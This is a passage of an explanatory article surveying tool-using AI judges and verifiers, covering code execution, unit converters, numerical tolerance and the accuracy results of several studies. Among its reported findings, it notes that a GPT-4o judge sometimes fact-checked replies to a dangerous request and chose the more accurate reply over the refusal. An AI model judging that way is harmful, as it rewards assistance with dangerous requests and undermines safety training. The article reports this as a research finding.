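| QwQ-32B, prompted, no code | 90.3 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 84.8 |

Code improved every result by 3 to 10 points. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on text scored almost the same as the model trained with code but tested without it, so the gains weren't simply due to the second model depending on a tool it no longer had. But the prompted QwQ-32B, which had no code, came within 2 points of the best checker on the two harder collections.

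Tang and colleagues also read 60 steps on which the verdicts with and without code differed. The version with code was right on 43 and wrong on 17, so it introduced about two errors for every five it corrected. It did best at counting, adding up values and looking up particular cells.

These accuracies cover all steps, and a judge that accepted every step would be right about 71% of the time. They don't show how much of the gain came from catching more errors and how much from raising fewer false alarms. Better step verdicts also didn't always help to choose between solutions. On the two harder collections, the 7-billion-parameter checker picked a right answer in 53% and 60% of cases, compared with 56% and 62% for a majority vote.

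*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) measures misses more directly, though on computer programs instead of worked solutions. The study took 13,472 programs, inserted a surplus bracket into 59.6% of them and had a judge mark them all again without running them. A surplus bracket stops a program from running at all, yet the share that the judge accepted fell only from 84.0% to 69.2%. If it went on accepting 84% of the undamaged programs, its acceptance rate x for the damaged ones follows from

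0.404 × 84.0 + 0.596 × x = 69.2

which gives about 59%. A version of the judge with an automatic gate in front of it fell from 83.7% to 33.6%, almost exactly what it would score if it rejected every damaged program.

A worked solution with an arithmetic slip still reads normally, and nothing exposes the error unless the judge tests the calculation.

### Tools for GPT-4o

Guidance about when and how to use a tool can partly replace training. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a system in which GPT-4o first decides which tools suit the two answers, choosing from web search to check facts, code execution and a mathematics checker. It then reads the results and chooses the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides. The mathematics checker also runs code, but it has specific instructions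 to check the arithmetic because the general code tool worked poorly on mathematics in early trials.

On 483 math problems from the RewardMATH test, a plain prompt asking for the better answer was right 75.4% of the time, and the system with tools was right 92.8% of the time. A longer prompt that made GPT-4o write its own answer before judging scored 87.9% without tools and 92.6% with them. Much of the improvement over the plain prompt was therefore possible without running code.

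On a second set, the longer prompt without tools beat every version with tools. This set had 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had got wrong, each with the model's wrong answer and a correct one. The systems with tools agreed with the labels only about 56% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few problems.

I suspect the choice of problems explains the poor result. GPT-4o was judging its own mistakes, and if it had misread a problem when solving it, it could easily repeat the misreading in its program. Code would help only where the original mistake was in the calculation.

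The tools helped far more with difficult programming problems, where accuracy with the longer prompt rose from 38% to 72%. Accuracy fell by up to 9 points on easy programming problems, where GPT-4o was already right more than 97% of the time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running the code added noise.

Giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search with no further guidance didn't notably improve its accuracy on any of four test sets. With the longer prompt, it often failed to return a readable verdict. The untrained Qwen3 judges had similar trouble.

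### Units and rounding

Code is better suited to the narrower task of comparing a final answer with a reference answer. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do this with a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The model is instructed to ignore errors in the reasoning, so it would accept solution D.

The reward encourages it to use the tools:

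| | Used a tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

TIR-Judge loses most of its reward if it runs code on a safety question. CoSineVerifier gets a bonus for any correct verdict it reaches using a tool, even if it didn't need the tool.

The table compares its accuracy on three tests with that of the model it started from and two verifiers without tools.

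| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Sci-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 94.7 | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| CoSineVerifier 4B, with tools | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| CoSineVerifier 32B, no tools | 95.7 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| OpenAI o3, no tools | 96.1 | 88.7 | 87.5 |

The small model with tools led the others on all three, but by only 0.5 to 3.3 points. Feng and colleagues found that when it used a tool, its verdict was right 76.9% of the time before reinforcement learning and 90.0% of the time afterwards.

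One of their examples shows how much can depend on the numerical tolerance. A block slides down a wedge that can itself move, and the solution ignores the wedge's acceleration. It gets

t = √(8 ÷ (5 − 2.5√3))

or about 3.46 seconds. The reference answer is about 3.44. The solution then simplifies its expression incorrectly, which changes the final answer to 4.89 seconds. CoSineVerifier calculates the two final answers, sees that they differ and rejects the solution.

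Without the algebra mistake, the answer would have been 0.4% too high, and a 1% tolerance would have accepted it despite the faulty physics. CoSineVerifier's instructions treat numbers as equal if they agree to two decimal places. That rule would have rejected the answer, but it is much too loose for small quantities, since 0.001 and 0.004 both round to 0.00.

The instructions also allow an answer with no unit, such as 16 where the reference is 16 km. This prevents many false alarms, but the verifier then can't check whether the answer is in kilometres.

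### Programs that test the wrong thing

A judge's program can run without error and still compute the wrong thing. In another of Feng and colleagues' examples, the solution gives an energy of −7.00 kJ/mol and the reference is 5.48 × 10²² electronvolts per mole. CoSineVerifier entered 7.0 into the unit converter, without the minus sign, and got 4.37 × 10²². It rejected the answer because the magnitudes differ. If the reference had been 4.37 × 10²², the same conversion could have led it to accept an answer with the wrong sign.

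The table checkers that Tang and colleagues studied sometimes made mistakes about whether the header counted as a row, so their programs read the wrong cells. Other programs printed most of the table, which left the model to find the relevant value in the printed text.

A judge that misreads the problem the same way solution C does can write that misreading into its program, and the program's output then looks like independent support for C's answer.

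A judge can also pick the wrong tool. Findeis and colleagues read 30 wrong verdicts on chat and safety questions and found that the judge had done this in 9 of them. In some of the 9, it fact-checked the replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate reply over the refusal.

*LinAlg-Bench* (2026) gives its judge less freedom. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, solves each linear algebra problem before it reads the solution, and the researchers compare its work with SymPy's results. For eigenvalues, the one topic on which Gemini isn't fully reliable, it receives SymPy's answer. It then only has to find the first wrong value in the solution. A fixed rule classifies an arithmetic error as a sign error if the wrong and correct values differ only in sign.

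### Correct results that the model doesn't use

A model may reach the wrong conclusion even when it is given the correct result of a calculation. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models predict the output of short Python programs. For each of 439 cases in which a model had gone wrong because of a miscalculation, they wrote a line of code by hand to do the calculation correctly. They then gave the model its own correct reasoning up to the miscalculation and the true result, and asked it to finish.

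| Model | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 36 | 56% |
| o4-mini | 71 | 32 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 131 | 56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 155 | 57 | 63% |
| All four | 439 | 181 | 59% |

Some models failed to incorporate the result into their reasoning. Others made another mistake in a loop or branch of the program, and some introduced new errors.

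A tool-using judge would have a harder job because it would have to find the miscalculation and write the code itself. The 59% may also overstate the tool's benefit. Abdollahi and colleagues didn't have the models try again without the correct result, and a second attempt alone would probably have fixed some of the errors.

In Yang and Wang's tests, Claude Opus models calculated that a beam was overloaded and still marked the design as solved. The models were solving problems rather than judging solutions, but judges can fail in the same way.

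The opposite risk is that a model accepts a faulty tool's output. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) includes a prompt meant to prevent this, which requires the model to check the program's result against its background knowledge, the task's constraints and anything it can work out independently before answering. For 17 × 23, a judge could estimate the product at about 400 and treat an output of 3,910 as suspect.

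### Code in place of an argument

Access to code can also weaken the reasoning around a calculation. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven models, each with and without a Python interpreter, on 1,000 competition problems for which code is useful but not sufficient. The table shows the averages, and its last three rows cover only solutions with the right final answer.

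| Measure | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution that were missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Preferred by GPT-5 for its reasoning | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Score from a process reward model | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The models got more answers right with code, and o4-mini improved most, from 45.1% to 64.4%. Their reasoning got slightly worse by the other three measures, with some exceptions. For example, GPT-5 preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with code 58.6% of the time.

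A typical fault was to test many values and treat the pattern as a proof, which isn't enough for a claim about every whole number. This would be harmless in the notebook problem, because the budget limits the number of notebooks and a program can try every possible number.

Arithmetic and algebra errors became less common with code, while faulty logic and unsupported assumptions became more common for nearly every model. Solutions with many program runs looked worst, but models probably run more programs on harder problems, so the extra runs may not be the cause.

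Solutions that models write with code should therefore contain fewer errors that recomputation would catch and more gaps in the argument that it would not, which changes what a judge should look for. A judge that runs code could also fall into the same habit, confirming by a quick search that 25 is right and paying little attention to the steps. This is a guess, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested only solvers.

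Two remedies, both tried on GPT-4.1, helped partially. The first was a one-sentence instruction to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 preferred the resulting solutions to those of the ordinary version with code in 52.7% of comparisons, but the share of right answers fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second was to train the model on pairs of solutions with the same results, one well argued and one that relied on program output. This raised GPT-5's preference rate to 58.2% and the share of right answers to 27.6%.
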